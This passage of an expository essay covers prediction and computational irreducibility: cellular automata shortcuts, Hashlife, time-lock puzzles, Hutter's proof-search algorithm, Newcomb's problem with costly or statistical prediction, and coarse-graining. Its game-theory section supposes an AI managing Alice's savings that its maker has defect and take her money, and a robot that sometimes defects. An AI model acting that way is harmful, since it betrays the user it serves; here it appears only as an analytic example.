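Rule 30 is almost as simple, but nothing cancels in the same way. A cell becomes black if either its left neighbour was black or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) was, but not both. The resulting pattern looks random. Zwirn and Delahaye list rules 30 and 110 as candidates for irreducibility because they see no obvious way to compute a distant row directly. They leave open whether any of the 256 rules is irreducible.

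Zwirn and Delahaye call a function f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) must produce, in order, intermediate results from which one can recover f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) with little extra work. They don't require the program to produce those exact values, because a program can simulate a system without doing so. For example, it could store every row of a cellular automaton with black and white swapped, then swap them back at the end. Under a definition that required the exact rows, this program would make the automaton reducible even though it simulates every step. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than an efficient step-by-step program.

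Nobody has proved that any function meets the definition. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) calls this an open mathematical problem and says a proof is currently out of reach, even for rule 110. Krumm and Müller write that Wolfram's book contains no exact definition and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents a problem.

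The time hierarchy theorem shows that no program can match the contrarian on every input in much less time. It doesn't fill this gap, because a program that takes just as long might still match the contrarian without going through anything like its states.

Experiments can't settle the matter either, although they can rule out some shortcuts. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011), Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten looked for shortcuts for every Turing machine with two symbols and three or four states, using software that finds formulas for number sequences. When the software fails to find a shortcut, one may still exist. In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram compared the running times of small Turing machines that compute the same function. This can identify the fastest machine of a given size, but a larger one might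 be faster.

### Fast-forwarding the Game of Life

Some authors infer that a system is irreducible because it is *Turing-complete*, meaning that it can run any program. Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is Turing-complete, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) concludes from this that finding the state of one of its cells requires simulating every step, "without shortcuts". *Conway's Game of Life as an Analogue to a Habitable World* (McCrum and Kee, 2024) argues in the same way about the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

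In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell stays alive in the next generation if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead. People have built patterns that work as computers under these rules. McCrum and Kee argue that anyone who could predict generation 10,000 from generation 1 could determine the outcome of any program, which Turing showed to be impossible. They conclude that the only way to find generation 10,000 is to work through all the generations in between.

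The halting problem concerns what a program does given unlimited time. We can always compute generation 10,000 of a finite pattern, at least by applying the rules 9,999 times, so the halting problem is irrelevant to how quickly we can do so.

The conclusion is also false for many patterns. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four generations, one square further along a diagonal. A predictor who has checked four generations can know, without computing the rest, that a glider alone on an empty grid will have moved a million squares after four million generations. An even simpler example is an all-white row in Rule 110, which stays white forever.

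*Hashlife*, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984), works on any pattern and exploits regularities such as gliders without needing a separate rule for each. Influence spreads by at most one cell per generation, so an 8 × 8 block of cells determines what its central 4 × 4 block will be two generations later. Hashlife calculates this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same 8 × 8 block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time.

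Hashlife then builds the answers for larger blocks from those for smaller ones. A 16 × 16 block contains nine overlapping 8 × 8 blocks. Hashlife combines their stored answers to get the middle of the large block two generations later, then repeats the procedure to get its central 8 × 8 block after four generations, and stores that answer too. Each time the side of the block doubles, so does the number of generations Hashlife can skip. With a block 1,024 cells wide, it can skip 256 generations.

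When a pattern repeats itself, Hashlife has already stored almost every block it needs. One example is the glider gun, which Zwirn describes as producing a new glider every 30 steps. Hashlife can advance a gun by billions of generations with far less work than simulating each one. On a disordered pattern it finds few repeats, and storing and looking up blocks can make it slower than an ordinary simulation. It gives the exact state in both cases.

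Hashlife still simulates the smallest blocks step by step, but only once for each distinct block, rather than each time the block appears. It never produces most of the generations it skips, which refutes the claim that one must work through every generation.

Because Life is Turing-complete, a pattern in it can run a program like the contrarian, so no method can speed up every pattern the way Hashlife speeds up a glider gun. This is again a limit on general methods, and a particular pattern may still have a shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also points out that many problems about cellular automata are *P-complete*, which means that if dividing the work among many processors could dramatically speed up one of them, it could do the same for every problem solvable in a reasonable number of steps. Most computer scientists doubt that this can be done, but nobody has proved it impossible.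 Whether one processor could take fewer steps is a separate question.

The other programs a machine could run don't affect how hard it is to predict the output of the one it is running. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but when it runs a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to 100, we can predict the result with Gauss's formula.

Similarly, an agent that can perform irreducible computations does not necessarily perform one when it chooses between one box and two. This holds even if Azadi (2025) is right to argue, in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, that an autonomous agent able to pursue arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete and can therefore perform irreducible computations.

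A separate problem with Azadi's formal definition is that no process whose running time keeps growing can satisfy it. Under the definition, a process is irreducible if, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that produces its output from its input is about as long as the process's running time. But the process's own program produces that output and has the same length for every input, so the shortest program can't keep getting longer as the running time grows. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected a definition based on the complexity of outputs for a related reason. If a function's only outputs are 0 and 1, as with the two possible choices in Newcomb's game, neither output can be complex, however much work it takes to find.

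### Shortcuts that depend on knowledge

Anyone who studies rule 90 can find its shortcut. For other programs, using the shortcut may require a fact that is very hard to work out from the code. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner, 1996) presents such programs, designed to keep an encrypted message unreadable until a computer has worked on it for a chosen length of time.

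Their puzzle squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number called the modulus. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers does not help much.

Suppose an agent starts with 2 and squares the number ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 143. It takes one box if the final result is even. The first two results are 4 and 16. The third squaring gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 113. The next seven results are 42, 48, 16, 113, 42, 48 and 16. The last is even, so the agent takes one box.

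A predictor who knows that 143 = 11 × 13 can find the final remainder faster. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2^1,024, because each squaring doubles the exponent. The powers of 2 leave remainders that repeat every 10 powers on division by 11 and every 12 on division by 13, so on division by 143 they repeat every 60, the least common multiple of 10 and 12. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, 2^1,024 leaves the same remainder as 2^4, which is 16.

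With numbers this small, the saving is slight, and anyone can find the factors or notice that the results repeat every four squarings. But suppose the modulus is the product of two secret primes and has about 600 digits, and the agent squares a trillion times. Someone who knows the primes can reduce the exponent in about 40 squarings and then finish with a few thousand multiplications. Nobody knows how to avoid the trillion squarings without the primes, and no known method can find the primes of a well-chosen modulus of that size with existing computers. That doesn't prove that no other shortcut exists, so the puzzle's security rests on the assumption that nobody will find one.

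Two predictors with the same agent's complete code can therefore need very different amounts of computation to predict it. The person who chose the primes can predict the agent almost immediately, while someone who doesn't know them may, as far as anyone knows, have to do the same trillion squarings as the agent.

The primes give the predictor a shortcut it can verify, unlike an answer read off a card. The predictor can multiply the two numbers it receives to check that they give the modulus, and then prove that the faster calculation gives the agent's choice.

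## How much computing does a predictor save once the search for a shortcut is paid for?

To use a shortcut, Omega has to find a simpler algorithm, prove that it matches the agent, and then run it. The anonymous commenter under Solvent's post thought the proof alone was enough. Gauss's formula is quick to use, but somebody first had to discover it and prove it by induction. A predictor has to do the search and the proof once per program, and run the shortcut once per prediction. If it meets an unfamiliar agent and has to predict it only once, simulating the agent will usually take less computing than finding and proving a shortcut.

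### How long a proof has to be

A predictor can always prove what an agent will choose by recording its run. For the agent that adds up 1,000 marks, the proof could begin "after one mark the total is 1, after two marks it is 0" and continue through the last mark and the comparison with 0. This proof has at least one line per step, so it is at least as long as the run. If each line records the agent's whole memory, the proof for a run of t steps can take on the order of t² symbols, because the run can fill about t cells of memory. The predictor has to work out the agent's state at each step to write the line for that step, so writing the proof amounts to simulating the agent.

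A proof by induction can be far shorter than the run it describes. The proof that Gauss's formula matches a loop adding the numbers from 1 to n is the same length for a hundred passes as for a trillion, apart from the 13 digits needed to write a trillion. Other general arguments grow slowly with the length of the run. For example, one can prove what the cellular automaton rule 90 does over 1,024 steps by applying the doubling argument ten times, and each doubling of the number of steps adds only one more application.

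Even a short proof may be hard to find. Checking a proof is comparatively easy, and Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, estimates that checking time grows with the square of the proof's length. But suppose a predictor has no idea what the proof looks like and tries every string of bits in order of length. There are about a trillion strings of up to 39 bits. If the agent's run takes a trillion steps, this blind search can finish before the run does only if there is a proof of fewer than five characters, which is too short for any useful proof.

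Practical software uses known rules to guide its search. LLVM needs very little time to try its rules because its programmers did the hard part of the search when they devised them.

### Searching through every possible proof

Hutter nevertheless built an algorithm around a blind search, and proved that on large enough inputs it comes close to the speed of any certified shortcut. It starts with a program, here the agent, and an input x, and does three jobs in parallel:

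1. With 10% of its steps, it goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program p gives the same output as the agent on every input, and that p never takes more than t_p(x) steps on input x. When it finds one, it adds p and the time limit t_p to a list.
2. With another 10%, it calculates the listed time limits for the actual input and notes which program has the lowest.
3. With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest limit so far, or the agent itself if the list is still empty. It allows 1 step, then starts again and allows 2, then 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program at the next restart if it has found one. As soon as a program finishes, the algorithm outputs the result and stops.

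For every program p that has such a proof, the algorithm's total running time is at most

5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where d_p and c_p are constants that do not depend on the input. The factor of 5 arises because the restarts can multiply the running time by up to four, and the runs get only 80% of the steps.

Suppose the agent multiplies two n × n tables of numbers by the standard method, which takes about 2n³ operations. Volker Strassen found a method whose running time grows only as n^2.81. On large enough tables, Hutter's algorithm would take at most about five times as long as Strassen's method, without being given that method. This doesn't contradict Blum's speedup theorem, because the algorithm excludes faster programs that have no proof.

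The constants make the algorithm useless in practice, and Hutter calls his bounds on them "tremendous". If the proof is l bits long, c_p is 40 × 2^(l+1) times a factor that grows with l². For a proof of 1,000 bits (125 characters), c_p is more than 10^302 steps. A machine that had performed a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36. The other constant, d_p, grows exponentially with the combined length of the shortcut and its time limit.

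With a small agent, the algorithm finishes before it can find any proof. If the agent's run takes 100 steps, the algorithm tries running the agent for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then completes the run on the next attempt, after 227 steps across all attempts. The other two jobs bring the total to about 284 steps, nearly three times as many as the agent takes, and only 28 of them go into looking for proofs.

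Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims to replace the huge constants with a factor that grows only as the square of the proof's length. But the calculation assumes that the search stops within t_p(x) steps, and the modified algorithm doesn't reach proofs of length l until its time budget is 2^l. The search therefore still adds time exponential in the proof's length, unless the shortcut itself takes that long to run.

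Chedid also recalls Ray Solomonoff's idea of building new solutions out of references to old ones, which seems more promising. A predictor that had already proved roughly a thousand facts about similar agents could refer to each with 10 bits. If a new proof only had to combine three of these facts, it would be about 30 bits long, and the predictor would have about a billion candidates to try instead of 2^1,000.

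Hutter hoped that better theorem provers would reduce the constants. He also speculated that special proof formats, which sometimes allow exponentially faster checking, could reduce the constants to their logarithms. But in his formula, checking accounts only for the factor that grows with l², so faster checking would still leave about 2^l candidates to go through.

A predictor that used the algorithm would also have to rely on its own proof system. Hutter shows that the algorithm always gives the agent's output, but the proof system cannot prove this. If it could, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

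### When the analysis pays for itself

Suppose a predictor has a better way of finding shortcuts, and analysing a particular agent, including both search and proof, takes 10,000 steps. The agent's run takes 100 steps and the shortcut takes 3, so the shortcut saves 97 steps per prediction. Dividing 10,000 by 97 gives slightly more than 103, so the predictor saves computing overall only if it uses the shortcut at least 104 times.

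| Number of predictions | Steps if the predictor always simulates | Steps for analysis and shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,003 |
| 103 | 10,300 | 10,309 |
| 104 | 10,400 | 10,312 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 13,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 3,010,000 |

The predictor saves steps overall from the 104th prediction on, and over many predictions it saves almost 97% of them. If someone else had found the shortcut and supplied a proof that took 1,000 steps to check, the predictor would save steps overall from the 11th. But the search may fail, and if it has only an even chance of success, it isn't worth starting for fewer than 207 predictions.

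A predictor that doesn't know how many predictions it will make can simulate the first 103 and analyse the agent only if it needs a 104th. If the analysis succeeds, the predictor will use at most twice as many steps as it would have used had it known the number in advance.

Whether the predictor can reuse work across predictions depends on what the agents have in common. If a thousand agents have the same code, starting state and input, the predictor doesn't need a shortcut, because it can simulate one of them and reuse the answer. If they have the same code but different inputs, a proof that covers every input works for all of them. Hutter similarly notes that his algorithm's search for proofs doesn't depend on the input, so a version that saves its progress spends the time c_p only once.

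The predictor can also spread the work of finding a proof over repeated games with one agent, as long as the agent's program stays the same. If the agent remembers earlier games, the proof has to include those memories as part of the input. If the agent rewrites its own code, the predictor may need a new proof each time. Human players don't have identical programs, so a predictor can only spread the work of analysing them over many players if it relies on features that many people share.

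The timing of a predictor's computation sometimes matters more than the total number of steps. If the predictor has the agent's code a year in advance but receives the input only at the last moment, running 10,000 steps beforehand may be worthwhile even for a single prediction, because it can then answer in 3 steps.

### Agents that are costly to predict

An agent can make its choice take a lot of computing to predict by using a *hash function*, which scrambles data into a string of bits of fixed length. Designers try to ensure that the only way to find the result is to calculate it. Suppose an agent hashes its state, hashes the result, and so on a billion times. It takes one box if the last bit of the final result is 1 and both boxes if it is 0. As far as anyone knows, even the agent's designer has no shortcut for predicting its choice, unlike the maker of a time-lock puzzle, who has one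 for solving it.

The last bit is about equally likely to be 0 or 1. What the agent can expect to win depends on how the predictor deals with it:

| What the predictor does | Agent's expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Leaves the box empty | $500 |
| Tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill it | $500,500 |
| Calculates all billion hashes | $500,500 |

If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent wins $1,000 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is worse than the $1,000 a predictable two-boxer always wins. If the predictor tosses a coin instead, the agent also has an even chance of winning the million. If the predictor does all the hashing, it always predicts correctly, so the agent wins $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 the other half. A predictable one-boxer always wins $1,000,000, so the hashing is a bad strategy in all three cases.

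Nozick stipulated in the first endnote of his 1969 essay that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to randomise, for example by tossing a coin. Neal questions this rule and compares it to leaving the box empty if the player uses logarithms while deliberating. He also cites an alternative, in which the predictor fills the box with probability p if the player will take only that box with probability p. The player's expected payoff is then $1,000 + p × $999,000, which is highest when p is 1, so randomising doesn't help.

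Without a rule of this kind, a player could exploit some predictors. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the player is more likely than not to take only that box. A player who does so with 51% probability always finds the million and has a 49% chance of also collecting the other $1,000, for an expected $1,000,490.

Neal notes that an agent could also gain by randomising if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations. For example, if the predictor runs 101 simulations, each with its own random draws, and goes by the majority, an agent that takes one box 80% of the time can expect about $1,000,200. With only three simulations, an agent can gain at most about eight cents by randomising.

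It isn't clear that Nozick's stipulation applies to the hashing agent, whose choice follows entirely from its program. A predictor could set a computing budget for such agents and leave the box empty if it hasn't worked out the choice when the budget runs out. If it relied on simulation, this would also penalise an agent that calculates a billion hashes and then takes one box regardless of the result, whereas a predictor that reads the code can see that the hashes make no difference. So an agent that wants the million has a reason to make its choice easy to see from its code.

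### Games in which predictions have a price

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stated reason to spend resources on its predictions. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, studied games in which one player chooses whether to give up some of its payoff to simulate the other. They point out that Newcomb's problem resembles one of these games, except that its predictor follows a fixed rule and has no interests of its own.

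In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice walks out, neither gains anything. Bobble decides in advance what the AI will do. Since Bobble would gain more by having it defect, Alice walks out.

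Now suppose that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would always have the AI cooperate. But then she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to have it defect. The game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing their own, in which both players randomise:

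- Alice simulates with a probability of 5/6 and trusts blindly with a probability of 1/6. An AI that cooperates then always earns Bobble $25,000, and an AI that defects earns it $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average.
- Bobble has the AI defect with a probability of 7%. Compared with trusting blindly, simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, or $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs.

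Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, so both do better than if she walked out. But another equilibrium remains, in which Bobble usually has the AI defect and Alice walks out without simulating it.

If simulation becomes cheaper, Alice doesn't use it more often, because she simulates with probability 5/6, which depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Instead, Bobble, the AI, defects less often, and at a price of $1,000 it defects only 1% of the time. A shortcut that reduced the price from $7,000 to $1,000 would raise Alice's average gain by $7,500, to $23,750. Of that increase, $5,000 comes from paying less for simulations and $2,500 from Bobble defecting less often. At any price above $20,000 she would never simulate, because the information can't be worth that much to her.

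Kovařík and colleagues prove that this balance holds generally. If a player in equilibrium sometimes simulates and sometimes doesn't, the benefit of the information must exactly offset the resources used to simulate. A player gains nothing by predicting an agent whose choice it already knows, so when prediction uses resources, the agent must remain slightly unpredictable for anyone to keep predicting it.

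The same reasoning applies to a version of Newcomb's game in which someone submits the agent's program before the predictor decides whether to simulate it. Suppose the predictor simulates a program with probability s, and otherwise fills the box without simulating the program. A one-boxing program always wins $1,000,000. A two-boxing program wins $1,001,000 − s × $1,000,000 on average, which is less than $1,000,000 if s is above 1 in 1,000. If a run takes 100 steps, spot checks at slightly above this rate take just over 0.1 steps per game on average, compared with 3 for the shortcut. But spot checks only deter people from submitting two-boxing programs. If someone submits one anyway, the predictor will fill the box about 99.9% of the time, so it is not the reliable predictor that Newcomb's game assumes.

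Who gains from simulation depends on the game. Kovařík and colleagues show that if the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who might be simulated, cheap enough simulation makes an equilibrium possible in which both players gain. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can even hurt the simulator, as in this example, where the simulator's payoff comes first:

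| | Other player chooses L | Other player chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator chooses U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Simulator chooses D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player does better with L whatever the simulator chooses, so the simulator chooses D and gets 2. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the other player chooses R, knowing that the simulator will find out and respond with U. The simulator then gets only 1.

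Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In another example, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password with little computing and steal the money, the business would never start.

These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, even if that player randomises. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that it reveals only the probability of each action. In the paper's trust game, Alice deals with a robot sent by Bob. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

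Instead of a robot that always cooperates, Bob could send one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after seeing the odds. He can lower the rate to 5/6, or about 83%, where her average gain from trusting the robot is zero. She has already paid for the simulation, so on average she ends up $2,000 worse off. Since she can foresee this, she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks out. Bob exploits her just as the player who takes one box 51% of the time exploits a predictor that predicts whichever choice is more likely.

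Simulation can still help if Alice can trust the robot partially, for a gain of $10,000 if it cooperates and a loss of $25,000 if it defects. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, partial trust is better for her than full trust. Bob earns less from partial trust, so he doesn't let the rate fall below 88%. At that rate full trust earns Alice almost $5,900 on average, which gives her money to pay for a simulation. In equilibrium, Bob occasionally sends a robot that always defects, which gives her a reason to keep checking. Revealing only the odds also protects the business partners, because a simulation can't disclose a password that a player will generate at random.

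Kovařík and colleagues treat the effort needed to simulate the robot as fixed, but note that in practice Bob may influence it. He could obscure the robot's design if he wants to exploit Alice, or make it easier to understand if he wants her trust. They also prove that determining whether this kind of simulation would improve a game's outcome is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for all large games.

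*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) varies the model by having the players jointly observe simulations of their own game, which is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly. Kovařík and colleagues review some earlier models in which paying for a prediction doesn't guarantee a perfect one. In games with espionage, a player buys a signal that is only probably right, and in oracle games, a player who pays more has a better chance of learning the other player's choice.

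## How accurate can a cheap, approximate prediction be?

A predictor that tolerates some errors doesn't need a certified shortcut. How many errors it can tolerate depends on how the agent decides. Under EDT, an agent facing a predictor of accuracy R expects R × $1,000,000 from taking one box, and $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 from taking both. The two are equal when

R × 1,000,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000,

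so R = 1,001,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005. EDT recommends one box at any higher accuracy. Even at R = 0.51, the agent expects $510,000 from one box and $491,000 from both. The predictor has to be right in more than 1,001 games out of 2,000, and a coin would be right in about 1,000. CDT does not use this calculation, because the agent's choice can't affect what is already in the box.

If the predictor is right about a share R₁ of one-boxers and a different share R₂ of two-boxers, the same reasoning shows that EDT recommends one box when R₁ + R₂ is above 1.001. Overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be about 90% accurate by predicting two boxes for everyone. For such a predictor, R₁ is 0 and R₂ is 1, so their sum is below 1.001 and EDT recommends both boxes.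 This makes sense because the opaque box is always empty.

### Prediction from categories

Neal's statistical predictor uses ordinary facts about each person, such as height, brain volume, place of birth and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Four yes-or-no attributes like these divide people into 16 categories. The predictor needs the share of the population in each category, which it can find by counting, and the share of each category that takes one box.

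The second figure is harder to get, because people may not do in a real game what they say they would do in an imaginary one. Neal therefore proposes deceiving a sample of people. The predictor convinces them that they are playing a real game against a predictor of accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past players, and records what they choose. If the results would allow real predictions with accuracy R, the predictor starts the real games. Otherwise, it tries again with a lower R. Once the real games start, the predictor needs only a few measurements and a table lookup to forecast a choice.

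In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a first category, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a second, where 55% do. A predictor that goes by the majority in each category correctly predicts 89% of two-boxers but only 73% of one-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, it has to randomise, predicting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of the first. Both accuracies are then R = 0.770, and the overall share of correct predictions falls from 87% to 77%. Predicting that everyone will take both boxes would be right 85% of the time, but it would be useless for Newcomb's game.

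Two other examples give accuracies of 0.707 and 0.9412. In the second, 10% of people are in a category where 40% take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. Neal made up all these figures to illustrate the method. His more modest empirical claim is that categories of people differ in almost everything, so they almost certainly differ enough in this choice for a predictor to do substantially better than 0.5005.

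The closest thing to a measurement is a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal re-examines. Forty people answered dozens of questions about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate, and then faced a Newcomb choice for points worth about a dollar. The experimenters told them, falsely, that a program had predicted this choice from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. Looking back at the earlier answers, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers.

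Neal thinks this is probably an overestimate, because the rule was chosen to fit the same 40 people it was tested on, and only 14 of them took both boxes. But the rule could be much less accurate and EDT would still recommend one-boxing. One box held 20 points and the other might hold 250, so R₁ + R₂ only had to exceed 1.08, and it was 1.41 for this rule.

An agent's knowledge about itself can change how accurate it should expect the predictor to be. Suppose an agent knows it is in the first category of Neal's first example and that the predictor expects one-boxing from 13.9% of that category. The opaque box then has a 13.9% chance of being full whatever the agent chooses. For this agent, R₁ is 0.139 and R₂ is 0.861, which add up to 1, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

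If the agent knows its category but not what people in it tend to do, its own choice is still evidence of what they tend to do. Neal calculated what such an agent should believe about a predictor with R = 0.7 and two categories. An agent with no prior opinion about what either category chooses should expect an accuracy of about 72% if its category contains 80% of the population, and 63% if it is in the other category. In his most extreme case, the agent is in the smaller category and starts out believing that both categories lean towards two-boxing. It should then expect the predictor to have a 77% chance of being right if it takes one box, but only 29% if it takes both. Neal wouldn't count this as a proper Newcomb problem, since the two figures should be equal. But they add up to 1.06, so EDT still recommends one box.

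### Why Neal would take both boxes

Average winnings in Neal's first example show what he and the evidentialists, who follow EDT, disagree about:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First category (80% of people) | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category (20%) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

In each category, two-boxers win $1,000 more than one-boxers, because everyone in a category has the same chance of finding the million. One-boxers do better overall only because 73% of them are in the category whose boxes are always full.

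Neal argues that the choice and the million have a common cause, whatever makes people in the second category more inclined to take one box. He compares this to the *smoking lesion* problem, a variant of Nozick's story about the scholar's gene, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Neal knows of nobody who thinks a person who enjoys smoking should quit in that case. In a real Newcomb game, the causes would be a complicated mix of upbringing, reading, ancestry and much else. Neal thinks an agent that knew exactly how these causes linked its choice to the forecast should clearly take both boxes. He concludes that, since this holds whatever the causes are, the agent should also take both when it doesn't know them.

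He supports this with a game in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It finds out which choice most people in a population make, then fills all the boxes or none. The players know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice the majority makes. An agent who considers itself typical will think it is probably in the majority, so EDT recommends taking one box. Yet in every such population, each two-boxer gets $1,000 more than each one-boxer.

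The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects the step from known causes to unknown ones. The agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the agent learns the causes. These are therefore different problems, and an agent can consistently take one box before learning the causes and both afterwards. Anyone who insists that this difference doesn't matter is assuming that only causes matter, which EDT denies. Ahmed and Huw Price have also defended one-boxing on the ground that its average return is higher, as in the table's bottom row.

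Neal responds by supposing that, after the forecast, an agent unexpectedly gets the chance to pay $500 for a test that shows which choice the predictor's information about it points to. The agent would take both boxes whatever the result, so Neal thinks it should skip the test and take both now. But paying can be the better choice under EDT. With R = 0.8, an agent who is sure that it would otherwise take one box thinks the opaque box is 80% likely to be full. If it doesn't treat paying as evidence that the box is empty, it values paying and then taking both boxes at $800,000 + $1,000 − $500 = $800,500, compared with $800,000 for taking one box.

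Neal thinks it is irrational to pay for information that won't change one's choice. An evidentialist can answer that the test does change this agent's choice, since without it the agent would have taken one box. More accurate statistics wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept every number in the table.

### Predicting a summary without the details

Neal's predictor ignores how the agent reasons. A predictor can instead use a system's rules but track only a summary of its state, a method called *coarse-graining*.

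Gases are the standard example of a system that can be predicted accurately without tracking its parts. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains roughly 10^25 molecules of air, and nobody can predict the path of any one of them beyond a few collisions. But Sornette (2025) points out in *Mastering Uncertainty* that the gas as a whole obeys a simple law. Its pressure times its volume is proportional to the amount of gas times its temperature. If we heat the air in a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by 10%, wherever the individual molecules go. Pressure is predictable because it averages over so many molecules. Chance typically shifts an average of 10^25 independent contributions by about one part in three trillion.

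Sornette concludes that computational irreducibility, Wolfram's idea that some systems have no shortcut, depends on the level of description. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata, the rows of black and white cells that Wolfram numbered. Their method has four steps:

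1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Work out what every possible block becomes after N steps, given every possible pair of neighbouring blocks.
3. Choose a summary, which assigns a colour to each possible block.
4. Check that the summary is consistent. Whenever two groups of three neighbouring blocks have the same colours, their middle blocks must also have the same colour N steps later.

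If a summary passes the check, the colours follow a rule of their own, and one can run that rule instead of the original to predict the summary exactly. The summary has N times fewer cells, and each of its steps covers N of the original steps, so the prediction needs N² times fewer updates.

Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. Each coarse step covers three steps of rule 146 and removes one block from each end of a stretch of black blocks. A stretch of 100 black blocks disappears after 50 coarse steps, or 150 steps of rule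 146, and a predictor can work this out by halving 100. Changing a single cell can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area, but the pattern of black blocks stays the same at every coarse step if the change doesn't affect which blocks are black at the start.

*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) includes a simple model of traffic. Under rule 184, each black cell represents a car that moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Colouring each pair of cells by the number of cars in it (zero, one or two) gives a three-colour rule that shows where the traffic jams are without tracking each car.

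Israeli and Goldenfeld found a summary that passed the check for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect larger blocks would work for these too, but the number of possible summaries grows so fast that they could not search them all.

Neither paper reports how many of the 240 results are trivial, but some certainly are. Rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, so it can appear only in the starting row. If we colour blocks of five cells black when they show this sequence and white otherwise, every block is white from the first coarse step on. This forecast is exact but gives almost no information about what rule 110 is doing. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial, though *Prediction* cites it as if it made rule 110 itself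 fairly simple and predictable. They found summaries of the same kind for rules 18, 54 and 126, and their experiments with random rules suggest that nearly every cellular automaton has one if the blocks are large enough. Other summaries keep almost all the detail, such as one for rule 110 that reduces the 64 possible blocks of six cells to 63 colours.

So the figure of 240 doesn't measure how many rules have a useful summary. A 14-colour automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, which can imitate every other cellular automaton, is a more informative case. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a four-colour summary of it that picks out three kinds of lasting structure, and no block in the summary ever changes colour. They had to fill in some unused entries in the automaton's rule to get this result. Still, it shows that a system able to run any program can have a summary that is informative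 and very easy to predict.

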